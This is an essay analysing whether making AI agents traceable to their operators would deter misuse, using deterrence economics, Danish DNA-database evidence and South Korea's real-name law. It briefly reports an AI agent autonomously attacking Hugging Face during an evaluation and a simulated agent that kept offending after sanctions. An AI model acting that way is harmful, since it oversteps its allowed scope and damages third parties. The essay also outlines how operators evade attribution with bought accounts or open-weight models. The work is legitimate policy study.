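# Would Tracing AI Agents to Their Operators Deter Misuse?

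## The proposal and the theory of deterrence behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, running code or spending money, with little step-by-step direction. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its task. Most capable agents also depend on a provider, the company that hosts the agent's model and holds the account records. When an agent defrauds someone or overloads a website, the victim can usually see the damage but can't identify the operator. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have therefore proposed making every action of a deployed agent traceable to a person or company responsible for it. One reason is that somebody has to switch off an agent that misbehaves. Supporters also predict that people will misuse agents less if they expect investigators to find them.

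Economists and criminologists have argued since the 1960s over what makes the threat of punishment work. They usually conclude that the chance of getting caught matters more than the size of the penalty, which favours tracing. But this conclusion is narrower than it sounds, and the theory behind it also implies that a much better tracing system can have almost no effect on a determined offender.

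### What the victim sees and what the provider sees

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call the missing step attribution, which means linking an agent's observed action to the operator responsible for it. In their account, this is difficult because the victim and the model's provider each hold half of the evidence. In a romance scam where one agent chats with hundreds of people, each victim sees a persona and its messages, but nothing in the messages shows which company's model wrote them or which customer paid for it. The provider's logs link every call to the model to an account and record the input, output, time and session. But the agent's code and tools run on the operator's own machines, so the provider does not see where the text went or what happened there.

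The same problem arises when nobody intends harm. A badly configured price-monitoring agent can overwhelm another company's servers, and that company will have a long record of the requests but won't know whom to contact.

Agents are no more anonymous than people in this respect. They use the same networks, accounts and phone lines, and investigators can link an agent to its operator using platform records, payment trails and court orders. According to Chocron and colleagues, the problem is that each case needs its own investigation across several companies, and agents can produce incidents faster than investigators can work through them. They cite the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. It became clear that OpenAI's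 agent was the attacker only when the two investigations came together.

Investigators also have limited time to trace misuse, because providers delete logs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of which controls on deployed models are feasible, reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, with a zero-retention option for some customers, and that Google's standard period on its Vertex AI cloud service is 90 days. After four months, an investigator may find an account but no record of the requests made through it.

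### Identity checks, tracing and credentials

There are three kinds of proposals to close the gap. Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer" rules, would require providers to verify who customers are before selling them access. Tracing after the fact would leave sign-up unchanged but let an authorised body ask a provider which account was behind a particular action; Chocron and colleagues designed a protocol for this. Registered agent credentials would give each agent a verifiable identifier, linked to an owner on record, to present as it acts. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese scheme of this kind, in which one body knows the person's identity and another knows the agent's.

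Identity checks and credentials both rely on identity binding, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes as checking a legal identity and tying an agent or its actions to it. The name need not become public. The paper compares the arrangement to number plates, which anyone can read but a registry can match to a name. It also warns of drawbacks, including leaks of personal data and the discouragement of whistleblowers. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that agents are hard to bind because they have no body and anyone with their files can copy them, while checks on humans rely on a face, a device or a secret that belongs to one body. The credential therefore has to identify the agent's owner, and it is only as reliable as the check on that owner.

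Official bodies in Singapore, the United States and China have called for agent identity, according to a companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Consensus. The companion report makes "traceable identity" one of ten principles for managing agents. It lists three uses for identifiers, none of which is deterrence: letting others check whom they are dealing with, attributing actions afterwards, and supporting intervention when something goes wrong.

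Other authors do expect tracing to deter misuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends know-your-customer rules for large-scale computing power and describes the result as a traceable system "that deters misuse". Chan and colleagues write that attribution can "disincentivize misuse". In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want to connect every AI action with a human principal so that the law can assign accountability and provide deterrence. They all reason by analogy, chiefly with banking rules and number plates.

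Deterrence should target the operator, because there is little sign so far that punishment works on the agent. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) tested punishment in a simulated society of AI agents. In one of its studies, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and it treated a report against it as more conflict. One agent instructed to make trouble is thin evidence about agents in general, and Arbel and colleagues expect that future agents with stable goals and resources of their own would respond to liability. For now, courts and contracts can reach only the people and companies behind the agents.

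### Becker's model

The standard economic theory of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968). Becker treated crime as a choice people make by comparing costs and benefits, and he asked how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how heavily it should punish them.

Call the gain from an offence b, the probability that it ends in a sanction p, and the cost of that sanction to the offender S, in the same units as b. An offender who escapes keeps b. An offender who does not escape ends up with b − S. Weighting the outcomes by their probabilities gives (1 − p) × b + p × (b − S), which simplifies to b − p × S. Staying honest brings in 0. So the offence pays when

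b > p × S

Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, make the same comparison using utility instead of money, which allows for differences in how much people dislike prison or risk.

In the money version, the probability of punishment (p) and its severity (S) are interchangeable. A 10% chance of losing 2,000 and a 1% chance of losing 20,000 both cost an offender 200 on average. The first costs the state more, because catching ten times as many people takes many more police. Durlauf and Nagin add that if offenders dislike risk, a rare heavy penalty deters them more than a frequent light one with the same average. That is the basis of Becker's conclusion that an efficient system combines low probabilities with long sentences. Applied to AI agents, this is an argument against elaborate tracing and for leaving most operators anonymous while imposing ruinous penalties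 on the few who are caught.

### What the evidence on certainty covers

The evidence has mostly gone against that conclusion. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, has reviewed the research several times. He and Durlauf found little sign that increasing the severity of punishment deters strongly, but very substantial evidence that increasing its certainty does. Certainty here means how likely a would-be offender thinks it is that an offence will lead to getting caught.

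In *Deterrence*, Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third, and their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of a comparable group with one. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies followed young people past the age when they move to adult courts and face much harsher penalties, and neither found that they offended less. In one of these, the young men had noticed the change and put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher. The fifth study, a randomised trial on people who had not paid court fines, found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail worked well. Nagin concludes from the five studies that the threat of a first short sentence deters people,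 but that adding years to an already long sentence has almost no further effect.

Studies of policing are more consistent. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply. In a randomised experiment, doubling patrols at the places with the most crime cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

Nagin draws from this a more precise claim than the one people usually quote. The certainty of punishment is the product of four probabilities: apprehension, prosecution given apprehension, conviction given prosecution, and a sanction given conviction. Almost all the studies that show deterrence are about apprehension. He says the research does not address whether mandatory prison after apprehension deters anyone. The US National Institute of Justice drew on Nagin's work for its policymakers' guide, *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), but put the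 point more flatly, writing that there is "no evidence" that a greater likelihood of conviction or imprisonment adds to deterrence. A reader could easily take that to mean that researchers had looked hard and found nothing, whereas Nagin's wording leaves the question open.

This gives some support to traceability, since identifying the operator is the closest to apprehension that an agent's victim can hope for. But Nagin also thinks that most of the deterrence from policing comes from officers acting as sentinels, whose visible presence stops an offence before it starts. There is limited evidence that officers deter crime by finding the culprit afterwards. Faster responses to emergency calls did not produce more arrests, and better investigations probably do not raise the risk of being caught by much. Tracing an agent through a provider's logs is investigation, while an identity check at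 sign-up, or a credential that websites require before they let an agent in, looks more like a sentinel. In the Danish episode, the disappearance of the police also affected fraud less than robbery, which is a reason for caution because much agent misuse is fraud.

Researchers disagree about why the chance of getting caught should matter more than the severity of the penalty. Nagin stresses informal consequences, such as disapproval from friends and family or an employer finding out, which can follow an arrest whatever the court later decides. Criminologists call this "fear of arrest". NIJ's explanation is that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Impatience may also play a part, because the tenth year of a sentence is a long way off on the day of the crime. A taste for risk may contribute too, since people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of being caught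 than to the size of the penalty, which reverses the assumption behind Becker's conclusion.

If informal sanctions account for most of the deterrence, then naming an agent's operator will deter a company with customers or an employee with a career, but will have very little effect on a stranger in another country who uses somebody else's name.

### Does certainty work without a sanction?

Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, object to setting certainty of punishment against severity. In Becker's theory the two multiply. If police arrest 40% of offenders, courts convict half of those, and the average sentence is ten years, a prospective criminal should expect 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 years. If any factor is zero, the expected punishment is zero. On this view, studies that add arrests, convictions and sentences as separate terms test a formula that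 nobody proposed. Mendes and McDonald surveyed 39 analyses and counted 28 that fitted their argument. Analyses that added the terms almost never found an effect of severity, while those that multiplied them usually did.

Mendes and McDonald's logic is hard to fault, but their statistics are weaker. Durlauf and Nagin explain that errors in counting crimes can produce a false link between crime and punishment in studies of this type, because the number of crimes is the numerator of the crime rate and the denominator of the measure of certainty. Mendes and McDonald's preferred measure, total time served per offence, also has the number of offences as its denominator.

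Nagin still accepts the core of the objection. He notes that the researchers who ran the trial on unpaid fines called their result "the miracle of the cells", not the miracle of certainty. Getting caught has to lead to something unpleasant, though it need not be draconian.

Some recent work suggests that severity deters more than the older reviews concluded. The American Economic Association's *The effect of prison sentences on financial crime* (2026) summarises Finnish research in which prison for fraud defendants reduced their reoffending and discouraged misconduct among their colleagues. The evidence from speed cameras is mixed. Dušek and Traxler followed more than a million cars and found that receiving a ticket cut the rate of speeding by a third, while a higher fine reduced it only slightly more.

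Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, studied cameras in Queensland, Australia, and their results are directly relevant to the comparison with number plates. A plate identifies a car's registered owner, who receives the fine and has 28 days to nominate another person as the driver. In July 2022 Queensland raised all its speeding fines. It also raised the demerit points from one to three, but only for drivers 11 or 12 km/h over the limit. Twelve points in three years put a driver's licence at risk.

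Fixed cameras photograph the front of the car and usually show who is driving. Among drivers whom those cameras caught in the 11–12 km/h band, reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%. Gauriot and Wisniewska found no comparable fall where only the fine had gone up. Mobile cameras may photograph a car from behind, and among cars they caught in the same band, more owners nominated another driver. Gauriot and Wisniewska read this rise as consistent with strategic blame-shifting, though some of the nominations may have been honest, since an owner who used to pay a relative's fines has more reason to name the relative once points are at stake. The harsher penalty therefore deterred drivers who could be identified from the photograph, but it also gave owners a reason to blame someone else when the photograph identified only the car.

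### Five links

For the operator of an AI agent, p is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events having happened: that someone notices the act, that someone traces it to an account, that the account really belongs to the operator, that the operator is within a court's reach, and that a sanction follows.

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. The offence brings in b = 1,000 and a sanction costs S = 20,000.

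| | Own account, weak tracing | Own account, strong tracing | Bought account abroad, strong tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the act | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Someone traces it to an account | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The account is really the operator's | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The operator is within a court's reach | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A sanction follows | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a sanction, p | 1.35% | 12.15% | 0.225% |
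| Expected cost, p × S | 270 | 2,430 | 45 |
| Net gain from the offence | 730 | −1,430 | 955, less the price of anonymity |

With weak tracing, the offence is very profitable. Raising the tracing link from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies p by nine, which makes honesty the better choice for an operator who uses an account in his own name. The offence stops being profitable at p = 5%, which in this example requires a tracing link of about 0.37, so tracing can be far from perfect and still deter him. To deter him through severity alone, with tracing still weak, the legislature would have to raise S from 20,000 to more than 74,000.

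An operator who works from abroad through a bought account faces an expected cost of 45, so the offence still pays if that anonymity costs him less than 955. Better tracing would deter him little more, since even a system that found the right account every time would only raise his p from 0.225% to 0.25%. A penalty would have to exceed 444,000 to deter him, leaving aside the difficulty of collecting it.

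Either buying the account or moving abroad is enough on its own to make the offence worthwhile for him. If he stays at home, within reach of the courts, and only buys the account, p is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 1.35%, the same as before tracing improved. If he moves abroad and keeps his own account, p is about 2%.

In the example, stronger tracing also raises what operators will pay in the anonymity market, the trade in accounts, credentials and identities that hide who is acting. When tracing is weak, an operator's own account is nearly safe. A bought account abroad would reduce his expected cost by only 265, so he will pay no more than that for it. When tracing is strong, his own account is useless for misuse, and he will pay up to 955. Strong tracing therefore deters some operators but makes anonymity more valuable to the rest and more profitable to supply. Suppliers might steal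 accounts or recruit straw registrants, real people whose identities are registered for someone else's use.

An operator partly controls his own probability of punishment, p, which Becker's formula treats as set by the state. The factors he can control most easily are who owns the account and where he is located, and tracing doesn't change either of them.

Nagin's refinement applies to this chain too, because the evidence that certainty deters is about apprehension, which requires all of the first four links to hold. A system that strengthens only the tracing link produces account names, which are not enough for an arrest. Providers can impose one sanction without a court, which is to close the account, but an operator who bought the account loses only about what another one costs.

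### Careless, opportunistic and professional operators

Chocron and colleagues separate operators who intend harm from those who do not. When assessing deterrence, it also helps to divide those who intend harm by how much effort they will put into hiding.

A careless operator doesn't intend harm, but he has given an agent too broad a goal or left it running unsupervised. He chooses whether to take precautions, and the gain b is the time and money he saves by skipping them. He uses his own account and hasn't tried to hide, so ownership and reach are close to certain once someone finds the account. Traceability can help even if it deters nobody, because the victim can complain to someone who would want to stop the agent. Liability then gives the operator a reason to test his next agent.

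Opportunistic operators, such as a trader who wants a few hundred fake reviews or someone with a grudge, will misuse an agent if doing so is easy and looks safe. They use whatever account they already have and do not know where to buy another. The ninefold rise in p is aimed at them, and if traceability deters anyone in the ordinary sense, it should deter these people. How many of them stay deterred depends on how hard it is to learn the third type's tricks.

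The professional operator misuses agents for a living and pays for anonymity as a business expense. The limit of 955 in the example was for a single offence. If one bought account lasts for ten such offences, he can pay up to 9,550 for it and still come out ahead. He can also avoid providers by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, on his own machines. This leaves no provider's account to trace, and Chocron and colleagues place such agents outside the scope of their protocol. He loses some capability, as the Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Chocron and colleagues report that malicious operators still use hosted models, which are stronger and less work, so tracing could still reach some professionals, though they can switch to open-weight models if hosted ones become risky.

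With all three types, the p that influences behaviour is the one the operator perceives. Barnum et al. trace the idea of deterrence as a matter of perception back more than four decades. According to *Arrested Development*, policy must therefore assume that people's beliefs about risk change with the real risk. Whether they do is disputed. According to *Reassessing the Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, some researchers regard the poor match between actual and perceived punishment as a challenge to the theory, while others consider it uninformative. In *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, Apel takes the middle position that people know the legal penalties imperfectly but are sensitive to changes in enforcement, especially for things they do themselves. Queensland's drivers showed such imperfect knowledge in a government survey a year after the reform, when two-thirds of them could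 not identify the new lowest speeding bracket.

A tracing system that operators have never heard of will therefore deter none of them, however well it works. An opportunist who still believes that p is 1.35%, when it is really 10.8 percentage points higher, will go ahead and learn the difference only if he is caught. Experience can correct his estimate. In Dušek and Traxler's data, drivers slowed down immediately after a ticket and were still driving more slowly two years later. Operators can also overestimate p, so a well-publicised system may deter amateurs for a while even if it seldom identifies anyone. Professionals are probably the hardest to mislead, because their work depends on knowing the real odds.

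## Denmark's DNA database: when identification is hard to escape

The strongest direct evidence that people offend less when the authorities can identify them comes from Denmark. In 2005, Danish police began taking DNA from a much wider range of people charged with crimes, and three researchers used national registers to track what those people did next. Conditions in Denmark were close to ideal for deterrence, so the results show what tracing can achieve when offenders can hardly avoid it.

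### The 2005 reform

Denmark set up its DNA database in July 2000. It holds profiles of people and profiles from crime scenes, and a match between the two can give police a suspect they would not otherwise have had. At first, police could add people only in the most serious cases, such as murder, rape and robbery. The profile also had to be essential to a particular investigation, so someone who confessed to a robbery was not added.

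The reform passed in May 2005. It covered every offence with a maximum sentence of 18 months or more, including burglary and simple assault, and it dropped the condition that the profile had to be essential. It also let police officers take the sample instead of calling in medical staff. The share of charged people added to the database rose from 4% in May to almost 40% in October, and to nearly 60% by 2007.

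*The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) compares men charged before and after the 2005 reform. Comparing registered with unregistered people would be misleading, because the police had good reasons for choosing whom to register. But a man charged in October 2005 was much like a man charged in May, except that the police were far more likely to have taken his DNA. The study covers 66,911 charges against men aged 18 to 30 over two years on either side of the reform. It leaves out June to September 2005, when officers were on holiday, sampling kits were short and the new rules were only partly in use.

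After the reform, the share of charged men convicted of a new crime committed within a year fell by 2.2 percentage points more than expected from the trend. The reform added only about 35 more of every 100 charged men to the database, so if registration caused the whole drop, the effect per man added was about 2.2 ÷ 0.35, or a little over 6 points. Anker and colleagues estimate it at 6.5 points, a 42% reduction from the pre-reform rate of 15.3%.

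Several checks support the result. The researchers found no significant effect when they repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened in 2002, 2003, 2004 or 2006. Reoffending also fell further for types of crime where the police came to register at least 75% of offenders than for types where they registered fewer. The size of the effect is less certain. Adding back the summer months shrinks Anker and colleagues' first-year estimate to 3.7 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even the main estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 3 to 10 points.

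After three years, the registered men were 4.7 percentage points less likely to have a new conviction, against a baseline of 37.5%. Proportionally, this effect is much smaller than in the first year. It probably shrank partly because police took DNA from many men in the unregistered comparison group when they were next arrested. The fear of the database may also have worn off.

### Separating deterrence from detection

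People registered in a DNA database may commit fewer crimes, but the police also catch them more often for the crimes they do commit. Because better detection raises the number of convictions even as deterrence lowers it, a simple count of convictions understates deterrence.

Anker and colleagues separated deterrence from detection by looking at how quickly the police brought charges. The laboratory takes up to four weeks to process a sample from a crime scene. If police charge someone within three weeks of the crime, a database match is very unlikely to have led them to him, so a fall in these fast charges reflects deterrence alone. Slower charges reflect both effects.

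Over three years, registration reduced convictions from fast charges by 0.127 per man. If the database had only deterred people, convictions from slow charges should have fallen in proportion, by roughly 0.08, but they hardly changed. The researchers attribute the difference to crimes that the database helped solve, and conclude that police identified the offender 3 to 4 percentage points more often.

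From these two effects they calculated an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a shop raises a price by 1% and sells 2% less, the elasticity of sales to price is −2. Here the two quantities are the number of crimes and the chance of detection:

- Before the reform, each man committed an estimated 1.633 crimes over three years, including those that nobody solved. Registration prevented an estimated 0.523 of them, or 32%.
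- Police had been solving 39.9% of crimes. Registration led to 0.077 extra solved crimes per man, which is 4.7% of 1.633. That raised the chance of detection from 39.9% to about 44.6%, a relative increase of 11.8%.
- Dividing −32% by 11.8% gives an elasticity of −2.7.

So crime fell by almost a third alongside a fairly small improvement in detection. Earlier studies had estimated that a 1% larger police force reduces crime by between 0.1% and 2%, but it probably raises the chance of detection by less than 1%.

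The −2.7 elasticity is uncertain because it assumes that the database deterred fast-solved and slow-solved crimes equally. If careful offenders commit the crimes that take longest to solve, and the database deterred them less, then weaker deterrence, rather than better detection, partly explains why charges for slow-solved crimes did not fall as much. Anker and colleagues calculate that a 20% difference in deterrence between the two groups would move the elasticity to −2.4 or −2.9, and a larger difference would move it further. Still, matches between people and crime scenes rose sharply after the reform, so the database did help solve some cases.

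The other reason is that offenders respond to the risk they perceive. In Undark's *Do DNA Databases Make Would-Be Criminals Think Twice?*, Doleac concedes that part of the deterrent effect comes from television crime dramas, which lead people to overestimate what a DNA database can do. A man who gave a sample and concluded that the police would catch him every time perceived an increase in risk far larger than five percentage points.

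### Who responded

Registration reduced new convictions proportionally at least twice as much among first-time offenders as among men with earlier charges, although the estimate for first-time offenders is only marginally significant. Their chance of a new conviction within a year fell by 4.8 percentage points from a baseline of 6.1%, compared with 6.8 points from 18.3% for men with earlier charges. These figures, from Anker and colleagues' appendix, imply reductions of 79% and 37%. The paper's main text gives 71% and 30%, apparently because it divides by the average number of convictions instead of the share of men convicted.

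Men aged 18 to 23 became 9 percentage points less likely to be convicted again within a year. For offenders aged 24 to 30, the first-year effect was zero, and the estimated two-year fall of 5 points is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The sample included nobody over 30.

Fathers showed a fall of 14 points over two years, twice that of men without children. The group was small, so the number is rough, but it fits Nagin's view, from his reviews of deterrence research, that much of the fear of arrest is about what family and employers will think.

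### The American evidence is weaker

Doleac had earlier studied DNA databases in the United States, where states began collecting offenders' DNA in 1988. *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime* (Doleac 2017) compared people released from prison in seven states shortly before and shortly after their state widened its DNA collection rules. Having to give a sample reduced serious violent offenders' chance of a new conviction within five years by 4.5 percentage points, or 17%. For serious property offenders, the reduction was 2.4 percentage points, or 6%, but it halved and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for month of release. At three years, there was no clear effect on property offenders and only a marginal one on violent offenders.

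These estimates should be lower than the Danish ones even if DNA deters equally well in both countries. Doleac knew who was legally required to give a sample but not who gave one, and she could not separate deterrence from detection. Her subjects had also been to prison for serious crimes, whereas the Danish subjects had only been charged, and many had little or no criminal record.

In a 2012 draft of the same research, Doleac found the opposite effect on individuals. People convicted of aggravated assault were 23.4% more likely to be convicted again within three years if their state had profiled them. She took this to mean that the database caught more people than it deterred. The published version, which used a different specification, shows a small and statistically insignificant fall in reconviction for people with an assault conviction over the same period. Both versions found that larger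 databases reduced crime rates overall, but the finding about individuals deserves less confidence than the Danish one because it changed sign between versions.

*Evaluating and Quantifying the Specific Deterrent Effects of DNA Databases* (2014) followed people released from prison in Florida, and its results were closer to those in Doleac's first draft. It attributed a 2–3% reduction in reoffending to deterrence, only for robbery and burglary, and found that better detection raised recorded reoffending by 20–30% for most offences. Doleac criticised an earlier version of this analysis for measuring deterrence from the day a profile entered the database, a date the offender did not know. She thought deterrence more likely began when the sample was taken.

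*The Costs and Benefits of a Local DNA Database* (DeAngelo, Krouse and Quandt, 2025) estimates the deterrent effect of a database in Orange County, California, at 13.64%. Defendants there could agree to give DNA as part of a deal with prosecutors. Those who accept may already intend to stop offending, which makes this a weak test. The paper also cites a small study from Queensland that found no difference in reoffending.

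A registry can grow without catching more people. The law professor Carole McCartney, quoted in Undark, notes that the number of crimes solved with the UK's national DNA database fell in 2004/05 while the database was growing fast, and did not rise significantly in the next three years. If offenders notice this, the registry may deter them less.

If the deterrent effect is real, DNA profiling is a cheap way to prevent crime. Doleac estimates that preventing a serious offence costs under $600 with DNA profiling, about $7,600 with longer sentences and at least $26,300 with more police. Becker argued for rare but heavy punishment because catching more people is expensive, but adding a DNA profile costs less than $40 once the laboratories and computers exist.

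### What carries over to AI agents

Tracing an AI agent's actions to an account is like matching DNA from a crime scene to a profile. The table shows the five links between an offence and a sanction, both for the men in the Danish study and for operators of agents.

| Link | Men in the Danish study | Effect of the reform | Operators of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the act | Victims generally notice a burglary or an assault | None | Victims often see the damage |
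| Someone traces it to a profile or account | Police solved about 40% of crimes | Relative increase of about 12% in crimes solved | Weak without a tracing system |
| The profile or account is really the offender's | Nearly certain, because police sampled the man himself | None | Uncertain, because people can buy accounts |
| The offender is within a court's reach | Yes, all were residents of Denmark | None | Depends on where the operator lives |
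| A sanction follows | Charges led to convictions about as often before and after the reform | None | Varies by country and offence |

The reform made offenders easier to trace, and the steps that follow tracing already worked well. A DNA match therefore usually led to a man the police could arrest. Better tracing of AI agents would likewise lead to an operator the police could arrest, if he used his own account in a country with working courts.

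DNA also differs from an account because nobody can sell, lend or replace it. An operator can buy someone else's credentials, as the trade in registered SIM cards shows. Anker and colleagues point out that people shed skin cells constantly, so removing every trace from a crime scene would take planning and perhaps bleach. But they also note that offenders often leave fingerprints, which gloves would prevent. Many people evidently don't take even simple precautions, so a tracing system that a determined operator could defeat might still deter opportunists.

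The Danish offenders also knew that the police had them on file, because they were there when an officer took the sample. In the American states, laboratories had large backlogs, and Doleac thinks it very unlikely that offenders knew whether their own samples had been processed. An offender whose sample was still waiting therefore had the same reason to be afraid as one whose profile was already searchable. This suggests that the moment of registration matters for deterrence, as well as the later matching. An identity check at sign-up gives AI operators such a moment, but Chocron and colleagues' protocol for tracing after the fact has no equivalent, so somebody would have to publicise it.

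Denmark registered people after a criminal charge, so the study measures the effect on people already in trouble with the police. Most proposals for AI agents would register every customer or every agent, even if the operator had never done anything wrong. The large response among first-time offenders is encouraging, but these men had just learned that the police could catch them. The study also groups fraud with burglary and theft as property crime, so it gives no separate result for fraud, which AI agents are especially well suited to and which often leaves no DNA.

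The elasticity of −2.7 also can't simply be applied to agents. It describes the effect of raising a chance of detection that was already around 40% by about a tenth. In the invented example of the operator with his own account, tracing raised the probability of a sanction ninefold from 1.35%. Multiplying that increase by 2.7 would imply that misuse falls by far more than 100%, which is impossible.

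The greatest difference is jurisdiction. Anker and colleagues left out tourists and citizens of other EU countries who had no Danish social security number, whom they could not follow in the registers. Their results therefore apply only to people who lived under the police and courts that held their DNA. Unlike a burglar, an operator can use an agent against victims in Denmark from anywhere with an internet connection.

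## South Korea's real-name law for websites, 2007 to 2012

While Denmark registered people whom the police had charged with a crime, South Korea in 2007 made large websites check the identity of everyone who wanted to post. Legislators hoped that people who knew they could be found would stop insulting and defaming each other. Five years later the country's Constitutional Court struck the law down, partly because it saw no good evidence that the law had had this effect.

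### What websites had to do

Public anger over online abuse had been building since about 2005. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) describes a case in which a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway, and strangers posted her photograph and uncovered her identity within days. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) reports a series of celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments.

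The law took effect in July 2007. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2012), it first applied to portals and sites for user-created content with at least 300,000 users a day, and to news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every type of site. The number of sites covered rose from 37 in 2008 to 153 in 2009 and 167 in 2010, then fell to 146 in 2011.

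Most sites paid a credit-rating agency to check a user's name against details such as their resident registration number, the 13-digit identifier that every Korean resident has. After that, users could post under a nickname while the site held their real name, much as some schemes for AI agents would keep the owner's identity in escrow. The site had to keep the identity record while the post was up and for six months afterwards, and risked a fine of up to 30 million won if it ignored an order to comply. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, exempted blogs, members-only sites and social networks because it regarded them as private.

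People convicted of online libel already faced up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, then about $20,000. The real-name law was meant to make offenders easier to find. But Cho and Kim note that most large sites were already checking identities at sign-up, and that their existing members did not have to do anything new. The law probably did more to make users of those sites feel traceable than to make them easier to trace.

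### Did abuse fall?

The most quoted figure comes from the regulator and has circulated in two versions. Poynter (2012) repeats a report that malicious comments fell by only "0.9%". Global Voices, in *South Korea* (2012), quotes a fuller account in which malicious comments made up 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points in 2008. This is a fall to 13.0%, or about 6.5% in relative terms, which is still small, and there was no comparison group. If the 2007 figure covers the whole year, it includes five months when the law was already in force, which would hide part of any effect.

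Cho and Kim's study was better designed. They collected about two million posts from a portal's political forum, where people used nicknames, and counted those containing any of 34 swear words or 52 slanderous expressions. They compared the 60 days before the law with the 60 days after, and made the same comparison for the summer of 2006, when the rules did not change.

| Share of posts on the forum | Before | After |
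|---|---|---|
| Swear words, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Swear words, 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Slanderous expressions, 2007 | 31.19% | about 27.7% |
| Slanderous expressions, 2006 | 29.16% | 33.47% |

In Cho and Kim's data, swearing fell by 28% and slander by 11% after the law, while both had risen a year earlier. The slander figure corrects what looks like a typing error. Cho and Kim print the share of slanderous posts after the law as 22.73%, but their breakdown by type of user adds up to 27.7%. On a newspaper forum that already displayed real names, the law made little difference.

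It is harder to establish which users changed their behaviour. Cho and Kim attribute the change to frequent posters, and among people who wrote more than 15 posts a month, the share of posts with swear words halved, from 2.11% to 1.03%. But when they followed people who had sworn in the month before the law, they found a large fall among those who posted once and a rise among the heaviest users. This second result is probably an artefact, because the calculation compares each group with the average for all users in 2006, and somebody who posts twenty times has many more chances to swear again than somebody who posts once. The raw rates are more informative. Of the 199 people who had sworn in the month before the law, 31.7% did so again in the following month, compared with 30.2% in 2006. So the law doesn't seem to have made people give up swearing altogether, although heavy users may have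 sworn less often.

Participation fell only briefly. In the first three weeks, posts on the forum fell 16%, from 462 a day to 388, while the number of people posting barely changed. Over 60 days, the number of posts was down by about 10%. Over six months it more than doubled, which Cho and Kim attribute to political controversies, so the increase could mask a small lasting loss. *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (Cho, 2013) likewise found that the law reduced participation only in the short term.

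A study by Woo, Na and Choi found a much larger drop, with the number of people posting falling to about a third of its earlier level. Son, a lawyer who opposes the law, cites the study in *인터넷 실명제* ("Internet real-name system"), a 2019 debate with Jeong. Cho and Kim object that the study covered only ten days on either side of the change and used a small sample.

### Being known to the site and being seen by friends

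By the general election of April 2012, the regulator had announced that the law would end, and some news sites had stopped applying it. Many sites also let readers log in with a social-media account, which put a profile picture and a link to that account beside the comment. Cho and Kwon (2015) used these differences to compare identification required by law with identification people chose, in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*. They examined 13,219 comments on 26 news sites during the two-week campaign and counted a comment as abusive if it contained any of 651 listed terms.

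On sites that still applied the law, 18.1% of comments were abusive, compared with 11.5% on other sites. Of the comments from social-media accounts, 10.7% were abusive, compared with 17.0% of those from other accounts. This difference between account types was clearest among people who wrote four to nine comments and absent among those who wrote three or fewer.

Cho and Kwon's comparison does not establish that verification makes people ruder. Only five of the 26 sites applied the law, and Cho and Kwon had to assume that which sites did so was random. But the two groups of sites had visibly different readers. People who wrote ten or more comments produced 48% of all comments on the sites with verification and 21% on the rest. Cho and Kwon suggest that the trouble of verifying put off moderate readers and left the most opinionated ones, which would raise the abusive share even if nobody changed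 how they wrote. People who log in under an account their friends can see may also be politer to begin with. Cho and Kwon matched commenters on how much they wrote, but could not rule out such differences.

The results can therefore differ even if every study counted correctly. Cho and Kim studied one forum in the first weeks after a well-publicised change, when users had most reason to think they were being watched. The regulator's figure covers forums in general a year later. Cho and Kwon compared different sites almost five years after the change, and they suggest that people may have stopped caring about liability by then. A deterrent effect that faded as users learned how rarely abuse had consequences would fit all three results, but differences between the sites and between definitions of abuse could also explain them.

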